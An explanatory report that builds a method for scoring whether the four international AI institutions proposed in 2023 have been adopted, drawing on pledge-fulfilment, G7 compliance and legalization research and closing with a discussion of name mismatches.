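# Scoring whether the international AI institutions proposed in 2023 were adopted

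## The four institutions proposed in 2023

In July 2023, eleven researchers from AI companies and universities described four international institutions that might help the world manage advanced AI, meaning highly capable, general-purpose systems. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) outlined a scientific commission, a body to write safety standards and perhaps check compliance with them, a partnership to widen access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. Several bodies now do part of this work, often under other names and with narrower powers, so whether the proposals have been adopted depends on what counts as adoption.

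Ho and colleagues proposed a scientific body called the Commission on Frontier AI ("frontier" models being the most capable of their day). In August 2025 the UN created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel's role is close to the one Ho and colleagues proposed, though its name is different.

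The word "commission" does appear in the title of the AI for Good Global Commission, which ITU reports first met in July 2026 at a summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), it has 44 founding members from governments, companies and international organizations. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, co-chair it. ITU's *Strategic Overview* says the commissioners are to find "practical pathways to strengthen trust, support responsible innovation, and enhance human capability", and that their work complements that of the UN panel. Someone who searched for matching names would count the ITU commission and miss the panel, while someone who compared tasks would count only the panel.

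Comparing tasks is the better method, and it requires a definition of adoption. Adoption here means that a body performs a proposed function with the features the proposal required, whether or not the proposal helped create that body. Contributing to the body's creation is influence, which requires separate evidence. This report counts events up to 6 December 2026.

### Eight functions

Ho and colleagues began with problems that national governments might fail to solve alone, then turned to institutions. Companies may build AI that works poorly in the languages and conditions of poorer countries, or charge more for it than those countries can afford. Rules that differ between countries slow trade. A model that helps someone design a toxic chemical or write malware can do damage anywhere, so one country's strict rules do little to protect it from lax rules elsewhere. States that compete over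 AI also have a reason to regulate their own developers lightly.

From these problems the authors derived eight functions and matched them to institutions, noting which international efforts already existed:

| Function | What it involves | Proposed institution | Existing efforts listed in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support safety research | Studying and reducing the risks of misuse and accidents | AI Safety Project | None |
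| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Furthering a shared international understanding of both | Commission on Frontier AI | OECD, GPAI, G7, ITU |
| Develop frontier AI | Building cutting-edge systems | Frontier AI Collaborative | None |
| Distribute and enable access | Supplying systems, along with education, infrastructure and support for local business | Frontier AI Collaborative | None |
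| Set safety norms and standards | Guidelines for developing, deploying and regulating AI | Advanced AI Governance Organization | ISO/IEC |
| Support implementation | Helping others put the standards into practice | Advanced AI Governance Organization | None |
| Monitor compliance | Audits, evaluations, certificates and licences | Advanced AI Governance Organization | None |
| Control inputs | Managing or monitoring models, computing power and data | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Semiconductor export controls |

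### The four models

The Commission on Frontier AI would convene experts to write rigorous assessments of questions such as how regulation affects innovation, or which AI capabilities have both dangerous and beneficial uses. Ho and colleagues wanted an intergovernmental body with a clear buffer between its experts and the policymakers who answer to national interests. Their main precedent was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two international organizations set up in 1988. The IPCC (2024) assesses published research but does none of its own, and it sets out options without telling governments which to choose.

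The IPCC is an imperfect precedent for the commission. A recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers and the work of 234 scientists from 66 states, whereas there was little research on the risks of advanced AI in 2023. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" therefore suggested that the commission might also have to help build the field by holding conferences and publishing research agendas.

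The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set norms and standards for AI systems that pose global risks, and help states apply them. Its precedents differ in how closely they check what happens inside a country. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) helps governments agree on technical standards but leaves each state to interpret and implement them. Its auditors examine a state's capacity to oversee aviation, and ICAO states explicitly that they do not audit airlines or airports. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), as the Swiss financial regulator FINMA describes it, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and checks them through mutual evaluations of countries. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency go further, independently verifying under its safeguards that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses.

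An "ICAO for AI" would examine regulators, while an "IAEA for AI" might send people into data centres. Ho and colleagues ordered the options by intrusiveness, from self-reporting (as under the Paris Agreement on climate) to monitoring national regulators to detecting and inspecting large data centres. They expected agreement to get harder with each step. They suggested drawing states in by making access to AI or computing power conditional on participation, or by restricting imports of AI from countries without certification, much as states refuse flights from jurisdictions that lack ICAO certification.

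The Frontier AI Collaborative would address a third gap, access, and would be closer to a development agency. It would be an international public-private partnership that brings advanced AI to societies that commercial developers serve badly. It could contract for access to existing models, fund new ones, price them fairly, and help build the skills and infrastructure to use them. The obvious precedents are in global health. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, pools demand for vaccines from lower-income countries, and The Global Fund raises and invests more than US$4 billion a year to fight diseases including AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

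Ho and colleagues also suggested, more speculatively, that states might join a governance regime to get the Collaborative's technology, and that a neutral coalition with powerful AI of its own might stabilize a race between rivals. As precedents for this, they cited bodies that hold dangerous technology, such as the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority that officials proposed after the Second World War. The IAEA is therefore a precedent for two different models, as an inspector in one and a supplier in the other.

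The AI Safety Project, modeled on CERN and ITER, would gather leading researchers and engineers to work on making AI systems reliable and hard to misuse. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* provides for European states to collaborate on fundamental research and rules out military work. ITER is a multinational project to build an experimental fusion reactor. Ho and colleagues mainly borrowed the scale of the two projects, since they noted that their own need not be intergovernmental.

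The project's hardest requirement is access to models, which it would have to negotiate with leading developers. The access needed depends on the research. Outsiders can do some work, such as developing evaluations, through the interface that developers offer to customers. Research on a model's internal workings requires its weights (the numbers that training produces), though perhaps not those of the latest and most sensitive model.

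### Required and optional features

Almost every sentence about the four institutions contains a "could" or a "may", so nothing in the paper is a requirement in the legal sense. But some features are part of an institution's definition, and others are optional additions. The paper does not separate the two explicitly, so the division below is an interpretation of its wording.

| Institution | Required | Optional or speculative |
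|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Intergovernmental; convenes experts; assesses both opportunities and risks of advanced AI | Line-by-line approval of key texts; conferences and research agendas; a founding conceptual framework |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Intergovernmental or multi-stakeholder (open to companies and civil society); sets standards for advanced AI; supports their implementation | Monitoring compliance; controlling inputs |
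| Frontier AI Collaborative | International public-private partnership; supplies advanced AI to underserved societies; helps them build the capacity to use it | Developing its own frontier models; offering access as a reward for joining a governance regime |
| AI Safety Project | International; does technical safety research at large scale; has substantial computing power and access to leading developers' models | Intergovernmental form; broad membership from the start |

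Compliance monitoring is the most important entry. The 2023 paper hedges each time it defines the governance organization's monitoring role, using the phrases "possibly monitors", "may also perform" and "could monitor", and it omits monitoring from its conclusion. It also ties monitoring to a "future governance regime", so where states have agreed to no such regime, there is nothing to monitor. A standards body that never inspected anyone could therefore fully satisfy the 2023 description, but it would disappoint readers hoping for an equivalent of the IAEA. For this reason, monitoring deserves its own line in any score instead of only being counted in a total.

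The paper's table marks each function "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" against four objectives: spreading beneficial technology, harmonizing regulation, ensuring safe development and use, and managing geopolitical risk factors. The marks show whether a function serves an objective, not whether an institution must perform it, so they cannot be used to identify the optional functions. Monitoring has a "Yes" under geopolitical risk, while safety research has one "Maybe" and three "No"s, even though it is the whole purpose of the AI Safety Project. Dropping every function without a "Yes" would remove safety research and keep monitoring, which is roughly the reverse of what the text supports.

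It is less clear whether the Collaborative must develop frontier AI itself. It "develops and distributes" AI in the introduction, could "acquire or develop" it in the main discussion, and "acquires and distributes" it in the conclusion. The most natural reading is that buying or licensing models would be enough.

The proposal to control inputs is even less clear. Ho and colleagues list it under the governance body in their table, and earlier in the paper they suggest that the international community "might explore" it if dangerous systems come within reach of many actors. But their description of the governance organization covers standard setting, implementation support and perhaps monitoring, without discussing input control separately. The closest measures they discuss are inspecting data centres and making access to computing resources conditional on participation. There has been little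 progress since. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places international proposals for controlling computing power "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage" and says they depend on technical mechanisms, such as on-chip metering, that are not yet fit for purpose.

The number of items to score is therefore uncertain. The table has eight functions, but removing input control, monitoring and frontier development would leave as few as five. These three are among the more ambitious functions, so removing any of them will tend to produce a more favorable verdict. It is probably safest to keep all eight and mark these three as optional.

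### The 2023 baseline

Some of the work was under way before the paper came out, so a fair score should not count it as new. The 2023 baseline is the set of functions that existing bodies already performed in July 2023. The last column of the table of functions gives the authors' version of this baseline.

Consensus building was the field with the most existing efforts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, had its AI Principles and a policy observatory. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) published expert reports, the G7 had begun its Hiroshima Process, and ITU had run its AI for Good summit since 2017. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), the OECD's principles date from 2019 and were the first intergovernmental document on AI, and the OECD revised them in 2023–24. Part of that revision may have come after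 the 2023 paper, but updating an old text continues the baseline and should earn little or no credit.

Ho and colleagues listed only one existing effort on standards, the joint work of two private standard-setting organizations, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). For inputs, they cited the export controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands used to keep certain AI chips and chip-making equipment from China. The other five cells in their table are blank. Britain had proposed a Foundation Model Taskforce and the United States a Multilateral AI Research Institute, and Ho and colleagues thought either might grow into multilateral safety research, but both were still exploratory.

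The baseline table omits UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which member states adopted in November 2021. The export controls it lists are an odd fit for an "existing international effort", because they are measures by three governments, aimed at a rival, and no international body administers them. If coordinated national action counts in 2023, it is hard to refuse credit to similar action in 2026. A stricter scorer could reasonably leave that cell blank too, but would then have to be equally strict about later national measures.

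### Whether a taxonomy can be adopted

The authors attached three cautions to their models, and each limits what a score can mean.

Ho and colleagues left open whether the institutions should be new or "evolutions of existing organizations", so a proposal can count as adopted if an existing organization fills the role. For example, if the OECD took on the full work of the commission, that would count as adoption, provided the work went beyond what the OECD already did in 2023.

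They also conceded in their conclusion that their list of functions is incomplete, and they did not claim that their way of dividing the functions among institutions is the best one. They called the commission and the safety project "an obvious pairing" and thought the Collaborative could also absorb safety research. A scorer may therefore need to credit one body under two models, or split the credit for one model among several bodies. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) compares fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions, so there are many candidates to sort.

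They also did not claim that any of the four would work. They judged the commission's aim worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that a politically representative body could reach scientific consensus, and thought that less formal advisory panels might suit the pace of change better. The governance organization "may be valuable" if the risks are global and technical defences by single actors fall short. The Collaborative might do less for poor countries than other development spending would, and could spread dangerous technology. The safety project might pull researchers away from the companies where they are most useful. So a low score does not necessarily mean that governments failed to follow good advice. In some cases, governments may have shared these doubts.

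"Adoption" is arguably the wrong word. Legislatures adopt bills and governments adopt recommendations, but the paper presented a taxonomy, which is a way of sorting possibilities, and its authors called the models "idealized". Later summaries tend to omit this qualification. For instance, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the paper as a proposal "to create four international bodies".

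The objection applies to the grouping into four institutions, but not to their functions. Ho and colleagues declined to recommend the grouping, so nobody can fail to adopt it, and a world with three institutions or nine could fit the paper as well as one with four. But they argued that international efforts might need to perform these functions, found that existing institutions performed only a few of them, and defined each closely enough for an outsider to check. Whether some body now issues international assessments of AI risk, or audits compliance with an international standard, is a factual matter. The four models are still useful as headings and as bundles of features to check against.

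Scoring functions this way also keeps influence out of the result. The UN panel can count as adoption of the function whether or not the paper led to it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, now co-chairs the panel, but the idea is older than the paper, which cites calls for an intergovernmental AI panel from as early as 2018.

### Four difficulties in matching bodies to proposals

Even with the functions fixed, it is hard to match a real body to a proposed one. The real body may borrow the proposed name, have a weaker mandate, be national rather than international, or be created late.

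A borrowed name is a name or analogy taken from a proposal and applied to a body that does something else. ITU's commission seems to be an example, although the resemblance may be accidental, since "commission" is a common word and ITU modelled the body on its own Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development. Analogies cause more trouble than names. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) traces how proposals draw on the IAEA, the IPCC, CERN and ICAO, sometimes combining several in one design. Ho (2023), introducing the 2023 paper in the post *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, called such analogies "a useful start" but warned that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology. A minister who announces an "IAEA for AI" could be thinking of inspections, a fuel bank or something else.

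A body has a weakened mandate when it covers the proposed subject but lacks powers or duties that the proposal required. One example is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly set up alongside its scientific panel. Its agenda includes safe AI systems and the compatibility of national approaches, both central to the proposed governance organization. But it meets for at most two days a year, as "a platform to discuss international cooperation", and its co-chairs write a summary. The General Assembly gave it no power to set standards. The scoring scale determines how much credit a body gets for discussing the right subject.

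National substitutes are national bodies that perform, for one country, a function proposed for an international one. Britain's taskforce would be one if it did safety research for the British government alone. The case for giving such bodies some credit is that frontier states, chiefly the United States and China, host the developers of the most capable systems, and a national institute there may get better access to those systems than an international body that the host government ignores. The case against is that international institutions were proposed because harm can cross borders, beyond the reach of national rules. That argument is strongest for standards and monitoring, and weaker for safety research, since published results are useful to everyone regardless of who paid for them.

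Every score depends on the cut-off date, because a proposed body can take years to start work. Member states decided to create the UN panel in September 2024, fourteen months after the paper, and settled its terms in August 2025. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering seven domains from the trajectory of AI science to governance (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). With a cut-off at the end of 2024, the panel would count as a commitment, at the end of 2025 as a body without a report, and today as a body with a preliminary one. Three years is a long time in this field; Ho and colleagues remarked in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated. A later cut-off need not raise the score, because the General Assembly may decide at its eighty-second session whether the terms of the panel and the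 Dialogue continue.

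## Scales for partial adoption

Most of the institutions that might count as adoption of the 2023 proposals match them only in part, so the scale needs at least one value between yes and no. Researchers who track political promises face the same problem, because governments often do only some of what they promised. Their scales differ mainly in what they give partial credit for and how much they give.

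### Election pledges

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. An earlier manuscript (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) covers 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns and explains the method in detail.

Coders first identify the pledges in a text. A pledge is a promise of a single, definite step or result, worded so that researchers can later establish whether it happened. Soft language such as "we support" is acceptable if the support is unequivocal. "We will ensure that our government shows respect for families" sounds firmer but does not count as a pledge, because nobody could test it. Coders then compare each pledge with laws, ministerial decrees, budget data and secondary sources, and mark it as fully, partially or not fulfilled.

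Parties that went on to govern fulfilled 59% of their pledges at least partially (5,044 of 8,547). British governing parties, which always governed alone with a majority, reached 86%. The researchers working on Italy and Spain had recorded only two categories, so the main statistical comparisons merge full and partial fulfilment, counting a party that delivered half a tax cut the same as one that delivered all of it.

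Governing parties kept 89% of the 755 pledges to leave things as they were, and Thomson and colleagues excluded these pledges from their main models. Removing them lowers the overall figure from 59% to 56%. The effect is small because such pledges are rare, but it could be large in a list of eight functions, several of which had existing efforts in 2023.

In Germany, governments at least partially carried out 45% of opposition parties' pledges, sometimes because the governing parties had promised the same thing. A match between a promise and a later event is therefore weak evidence that the promise caused the event.

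The researchers also tested whether different people would reach the same verdicts, and found less agreement on what a party had promised than on whether it had delivered. When nine of them independently looked for pledges in part of the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto, pairs of coders agreed on 74% of the pledges on average. When seven researchers judged whether governments had fulfilled 40 randomly chosen pledges, pairs agreed 93% of the time. The second figure is somewhat inflated because a specialist on each country gave all seven coders the same evidence, so they did not have to find it themselves. Anyone scoring the 2023 taxonomy can still expect more dispute over which features Ho and colleagues required than over what a given body does.

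### G7 commitments

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has published annual reports since 1996 on whether G7 members keep their summit commitments. Under the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), a member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance and −1 for complete or nearly complete failure. It gets 0 if the government has launched an initiative but not finished it by the next summit (a "work in progress"), or if something outside the executive branch prevented the government from acting.

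Analysts average the scores across members and often convert the result into a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100. If every member launched something but finished nothing, each would score 0 and the published figure would be 50%, which many readers would take to mean that governments had kept half their promises.

The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assessed 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. It found average compliance of +0.61, or 80%, compared with 92% for the 2024 summit. The lowest score in 2025 was for a promise to develop a roadmap for a standards-based critical minerals market. Three members scored −1 and five scored 0, so no member fully complied, but the commitment still received 31%.

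An average across members can also hide which members fell short. Members promised to sustain investment in programs that help small and medium-sized companies adopt AI. Six of the eight complied fully, while Japan and the United States scored 0 for partial compliance, giving an average of +0.75, or 88%. This may be a fair summary for a promise about small businesses, but in an agreement on the safety of the most capable models, partial compliance by the United States would matter far more than one-eighth of the total, because so many of the developers are there. This is the main reason to score the participation of frontier states separately.

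The manual also has rules for earlier actions and double counting, two problems that arise with AI institutions. It generally excludes actions that a member took before the summit, but gives full credit if the member had already done everything the commitment required, such as ratifying a treaty, and does not reverse it. This rule is sensible for judging whether governments are doing what they said they would, but Thomson and colleagues' separate treatment of the status quo is a better model for measuring what has changed since 2023. To prevent double counting, the manual does not let a government use one donation to satisfy separate commitments on aid and debt relief unless it specifies how much goes to each.

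### The Solarium recommendations

The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to devise a strategy for cybersecurity, is a closer parallel to the 2023 taxonomy, because many of its recommendations concern the creation or strengthening of institutions. It made 82 recommendations in March 2020 and added more in later papers. A successor project, CSC 2.0, reports each year on their progress. Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, uses five levels:

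| Level | Test |
|---|---|
| Implemented | A law has passed, the president has issued an executive order, or the government has taken other definitive action |
| Nearing or partial implementation | A bill or order has a clear path to approval, or law or policy already covers part of the recommendation |
| On track | Officials or legislators are considering a measure, or there are measurable signs of progress |
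| Progress limited or delayed | Nobody has rejected the recommendation, but there is no bill and no known policy action |
| Significant barriers | No movement is likely soon, though a crisis could revive the idea |

The share of the original 82 recommendations at the top level rose from 22% in 2021 to 48% (39 recommendations) in 2024, then fell to 35% (29) in 2025. Nextgov's *US cyber policy goals have regressed during Trump 2.0 in 'unprecedented setback'* (2025) links the decline to the Trump administration's cuts to the federal cyber workforce. The losses included an intelligence centre for cyber threats that the Biden administration had re-established. The Director of National Intelligence announced its closure in August 2025. An adoption score must also be able to fall if a body closes.

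The headline figure depends heavily on how many levels of implementation it includes. For 2025, counting only implemented recommendations gives 35%. Adding those nearing implementation gives 70%, and adding those on track gives 87%. Giving half credit to those nearing implementation and none to the lower levels, which is closer to the G7 method, gives about 52%. Ma's text wrongly says that more than three-quarters of all 116 recommendations, including the later ones, are implemented or nearly so, but the accompanying chart shows 79 of 116, or 68%.

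Two features of the scale are poorly suited to judging institutions. First, "on track" and "clear path to approval" are partly forecasts, and a scorer who hopes for a result may apply them too generously. CSC 2.0 also advocates for the recommendations it assesses, although its willingness to report a sharp decline counts in its favour. Second, "implemented" can refer to a decision on paper. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director, for example, but Ma finds that the office cannot align spending across departments or resolve conflicting regulations. A scale that stops at the passing of a law would give this office the same mark as one with much stronger powers.

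### Measuring a mandate

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international arrangements along three dimensions that help compare powers. Obligation is the extent to which a rule or commitment legally binds states. Precision is how clearly the rules define the conduct they require, allow or forbid. Delegation is the extent to which states have given third parties authority to implement and interpret the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Duncan Snidal, one of the paper's five authors, also co-wrote the 2023 taxonomy.

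Each dimension is a matter of degree, and an arrangement can be strong on one and weak on another. If each is simply high or low, there are eight combinations, and Abbott and colleagues give examples of all of them. Five are enough to show the range:

| Example | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
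| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| World Bank | Low | Low | Moderate to high |
| G7 | Low | Low | Low |

The wording of a founding document helps indicate how strong an obligation it creates. An unconditional duty in a ratified treaty is at the strong end of the scale. Duties with escape clauses are weaker, followed by promises to "endeavor" or "seek to promote" something, recommendations from bodies that cannot make law, and finally texts that explicitly deny any legal force. UN General Assembly declarations are hard to place because they may sound like law and can influence later treaties, but the General Assembly has no formal legislative power.

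Abbott and colleagues warn that their table is not a strict ordering, which is a reason not to add the three dimensions into a single index of strength. A vague but binding treaty, for instance, is not clearly more or less legalized than a detailed but non-binding plan with an agency to carry it out. More of one dimension can also mean less of another. *The Concept of International Delegation*, a legal article that builds on their work, notes that precision may indicate a high level of legalization but a low level of delegation. In the negotiations over the International Criminal Court, for example, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime because it wanted to leave the court less discretion.

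None of the dimensions measures how demanding a rule is. If drivers normally go 50 miles per hour, "Drive slowly" might slow them more than a precise limit of 55. The dimensions also don't measure whether states comply. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out so that researchers could ask whether legalization improves it.

They also did not regard more legalization as better. Governments often choose vague or non-binding terms deliberately, and some of the 2023 models need little more than that. A scientific commission that writes assessments has no reason to impose duties on states, but it needs delegated authority to decide what its reports say. An organization that monitors compliance needs fairly precise rules to check against and a right to obtain information. On a fixed scale of legal strength, the commission would score lower for lacking powers that nobody proposed for it. The mandate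 criterion below therefore compares each body with what its own 2023 model required, and uses the three dimensions only to interpret the founding documents.

### Five criteria

The scoring rule uses the author's own tests to give a body 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five criteria. Three levels are coarse, but the evidence would rarely be good enough to tell neighbouring levels apart if there were more.

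| Criterion | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function performed | The body does other work, or only discusses the task | It does part of the task, or does the task for AI in general with little attention to advanced systems | It does the whole task, as the 2023 taxonomy defines it, for advanced AI |
| International membership | One country only, or no government or institution from a second country | Several countries take part, but the United States, China or both do not | Several countries take part, including both the United States and China |
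| Mandate | The founding documents contain none of the powers and duties that the 2023 model required | They contain some of them | They contain all of them |
| Resources | No staff or money of its own | Some staff or money, but without secure funding for the next two years, or without computing power or model access that the 2023 model required | Permanent staff, funding for at least two years, and any computing power and model access that the 2023 model required |
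| Actual operation | The body exists only on paper, or has closed | It has started work but has not yet delivered its main product or service | It has delivered its main product or service at least once and is still working |

Function is the kind of work a body does, or is preparing to do if it is new. Operation is how far the body has progressed by the cut-off date. A scientific panel that has published only a preliminary report might score 1 for function and 0.5 for operation.

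A body must also score above 0 on function to get any credit for that function, whatever its other marks. Without this condition, a busy, well-funded global organization that did something else entirely could average 0.6 by getting full marks for membership, resources and operation.

Membership needs a further rule because some bodies belong to larger organizations. If the UN creates a body, both frontier states count as taking part because they are UN members, unless one of them has voted against the body or publicly refused to cooperate with it. For a research project that is not intergovernmental, leading institutions from a country can count in place of its government. Requiring both states to take part is demanding, arguably too demanding for safety research, since good results can spread without China or the United States signing on. But the requirement would be of little use if it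 were dropped wherever it proved difficult to meet.

The mandate criterion covers only powers and duties. The 2023 models also require international form and, for the AI Safety Project, computing power and access to models, but these count under membership and resources so that a body does not lose points twice for the same gap. A body loses no mandate points for lacking an optional feature, such as compliance monitoring, which is scored as a function on a separate line.

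Sometimes there is no public evidence, particularly about budgets. The HIV Policy Lab's *Codebook*, which scores countries' HIV policies as "Not adopted", "Partial" or "Adopted", has a separate entry for missing data, so that it is not mistaken for non-adoption. The scorer can do the same here by marking the criterion as unknown and calculating the total twice, once with 0 and once with 1. With five equally weighted criteria, one unknown produces a range 0.2 wide.

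A single body can earn credit for several functions, but the scorer needs separate evidence for each. An organization that both writes standards and trains regulators to apply them can score well on both functions, but one conference on "standards and implementation" does not count twice. This follows the spirit of the G7 rule on double counting.

Scoring is harder when several bodies contribute to one function. Taking the best mark on each criterion from any of them can describe an institution that does not exist. Suppose a global forum includes the United States and China but has no powers, while a national regulator has strong powers over companies in its own country. Combining their best marks would give full credit for membership and mandate, even though no international body has any powers.

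Bodies are scored together only if they do different parts of the task and have a working connection, such as one body testing models against standards that another has written. The group must meet the same criteria as a single body. If only the body with the narrower membership does a part of the task, only its members count for that part. If the bodies have no such connection, the function gets the score of the best single body, and the text describes the others.

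### Combining the scores

In a hypothetical case, an informal group of regulators from a dozen countries, including the United States but not China, publishes detailed safety standards for advanced AI and updates them each year. Its members lend it a few staff. No government has formally given it the job of setting standards or helping others apply them.

The club scores 1 for function, 0.5 for membership, 0 for mandate, 0.5 for resources and 1 for operation. There are at least three ways to turn this into one number:

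| Rule | Calculation | The club's score | If its mandate rose to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the five scores and divide by 5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 0 | 0.5 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 if every score is 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the mean, a strength can fully offset a gap, so the club's regular output makes up for its missing mandate. Using the mean also requires assuming that the five criteria matter equally and that moving from 0 to 0.5 is worth as much as moving from 0.5 to 1. These assumptions are convenient but hard to defend in detail. But the mean rises with every improvement, so it is good for following change over time.

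If the overall score is the minimum of the component scores, a high score on one component cannot offset a low score on another. This makes sense where a function requires every component. An inspectorate with money, staff and 190 member states is not much use if it has no right to enter a data centre. But the minimum ignores improvements in all the other components. The club could triple its budget and persuade China to join, and its score would stay at 0 until it had a mandate.

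The all-or-nothing rule also allows no offsetting, and unlike the minimum it gives no credit for partly meeting every criterion. It is the closest of the three to the definition of adoption used here, which, read literally, excludes any body that lacks a required feature. But it would probably give 0 to most institutions in most years, and it could not distinguish a nearly complete organization from an empty announcement.

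The best rule depends on the function. The mean seems to suit safety research fairly well, since a laboratory with a vague mandate and plenty of money can still produce useful results, but the minimum is better for monitoring. Choosing a rule separately for each institution would make it too easy to reach a preferred verdict, so the sections on the four models list all five scores, with the mean as the headline and the minimum beside it.

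### Gain over the 2023 baseline

To separate progress from the 2023 baseline, the scorer applies the same tests to the situation in July 2023 and calculates:

gain = (score now − score in 2023) / (1 − score in 2023)

The numerator is the improvement, and the denominator is the room for improvement that existed in 2023. If a function's score rose from 0.30 to 0.65, the improvement is 0.35 out of a possible 0.70, so the gain is 0.5.

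The formula resembles a measure from research on environmental treaties. *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Helm and Sprinz, 2000) compares actual policy with two reference points: what would have happened without the regime, and the best result that states could have achieved collectively. The score is the improvement over the no-regime case divided by the largest possible improvement. *The Effect of Global Environmental Regimes*, by Sprinz and Helm, calls this score "a simple coefficient of regime effectiveness".

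Both measures use a lower and an upper bound but define them differently. Helm and Sprinz's lower bound is an estimate of what would have happened without the regime, so their coefficient estimates the regime's effect. The lower bound here is the state of affairs in 2023, so a new scientific panel adds to the gain even if governments would have created it anyway. Their upper bound is the best collective outcome for the environmental problem, while a score of 1 here means that a body matches a description in a paper, whether or not that body would solve a problem.

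Helm and Sprinz's bounds are harder to obtain than a baseline fixed at a given date. According to *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, they derived the optimum from estimates of the cost of cutting pollution, estimates of the damage pollution does (inferred indirectly from politics) and calculations of environmental impact. Nobody has comparable figures for AI institutions. The baseline is cruder, but anyone can check it.

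The gain is a poor measure when the baseline is high. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 also yields 0.5, although it could come from a single small change, and a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 yields −1. If the baseline is 1, the gain is undefined because the denominator is 0. This matters most for consensus building, where Ho and colleagues listed four existing efforts. Reports should therefore always show the gain with the two scores used to calculate it.

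### Agreement between coders

Written tests reduce the role of personal judgement but do not remove it. One coder may count seconded staff and a one-year grant as "some" resources, and another may count them as none. The usual check is to have two or more people score the same evidence independently and then measure how far they agree.

Suppose two coders each score two bodies on all five criteria, making ten judgements. This table shows how often each combination of scores occurs:

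| | Coder B: 0 | Coder B: 0.5 | Coder B: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coder A: 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Coder A: 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The coders agree on seven of the ten judgements, so their raw agreement is 70%. But they would agree on some of them by luck, and the raw figure also treats a dispute between 0 and 0.5 as no less serious than one between 0 and 1. Weighted kappa corrects for both. With the simplest weights, the size of a disagreement is the distance between the two scores:

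weighted kappa = 1 − (average disagreement observed / average disagreement expected by chance)

Here the coders' scores differ by 0.5 in each of the three disagreements, so the average observed distance is 1.5 / 10 = 0.15. The chance figure assumes that each coder keeps the same mix of scores but assigns them at random. Coder A gave 0, 0.5 and 1 in proportions of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and Coder B in proportions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Multiplying the two coders' proportions for each pair of scores by the distance between the scores, then adding the results, gives 0.40. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.625, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

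The correction for chance matters most when nearly all the scores are the same, which could easily happen with ambitious functions that nobody performs. If two coders each give nine 0s and one 0.5, but give the 0.5 to different items, they agree on eight of the ten items but show no shared ability to spot the exception. Their observed disagreement is 0.10 and chance would produce only 0.09, so weighted kappa is about −0.11.

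The 93% agreement in the pledge study is a raw percentage, but agreement would probably still be high after correcting for chance. If the 40 test pledges divided roughly as the governing parties' pledges did, with 59% at least partially fulfilled, chance alone would produce agreement on about half of them at most. Unweighted kappa would then be roughly 0.85 or higher.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as weighted kappa, one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it estimates expected disagreement from all the coders' scores pooled. It works with any number of coders and with missing scores where a coder found no evidence. It would be the better choice for a team scoring many bodies with incomplete public records.

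Only one coder assigned the scores in the following sections, so agreement between coders could not be measured, and a one-step difference on one criterion, which moves the mean by 0.1, should not carry much weight. A second coder would ideally start with the list of required features, because the pledge researchers agreed least when deciding what had been promised.

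## Borrowed names and changed names

Before applying the five criteria, a scorer has to decide which bodies to score and for which functions. Searching by name is the quickest way to find candidates, but it produces false positives, such as the ITU commission, and false negatives, such as the UN scientific panel.

Even the proposals use inconsistent names. Ho and colleagues call one institution an Advanced AI Governance "Organization" in their text and an "Agency" in their summary table, while Ho's post introducing the paper uses both "Commission on Frontier AI" and "Commission on Advanced AI". The word "agency" can mislead because it brings to mind the IAEA and its inspectors, and inspection is an optional part of the Governance Organization model.

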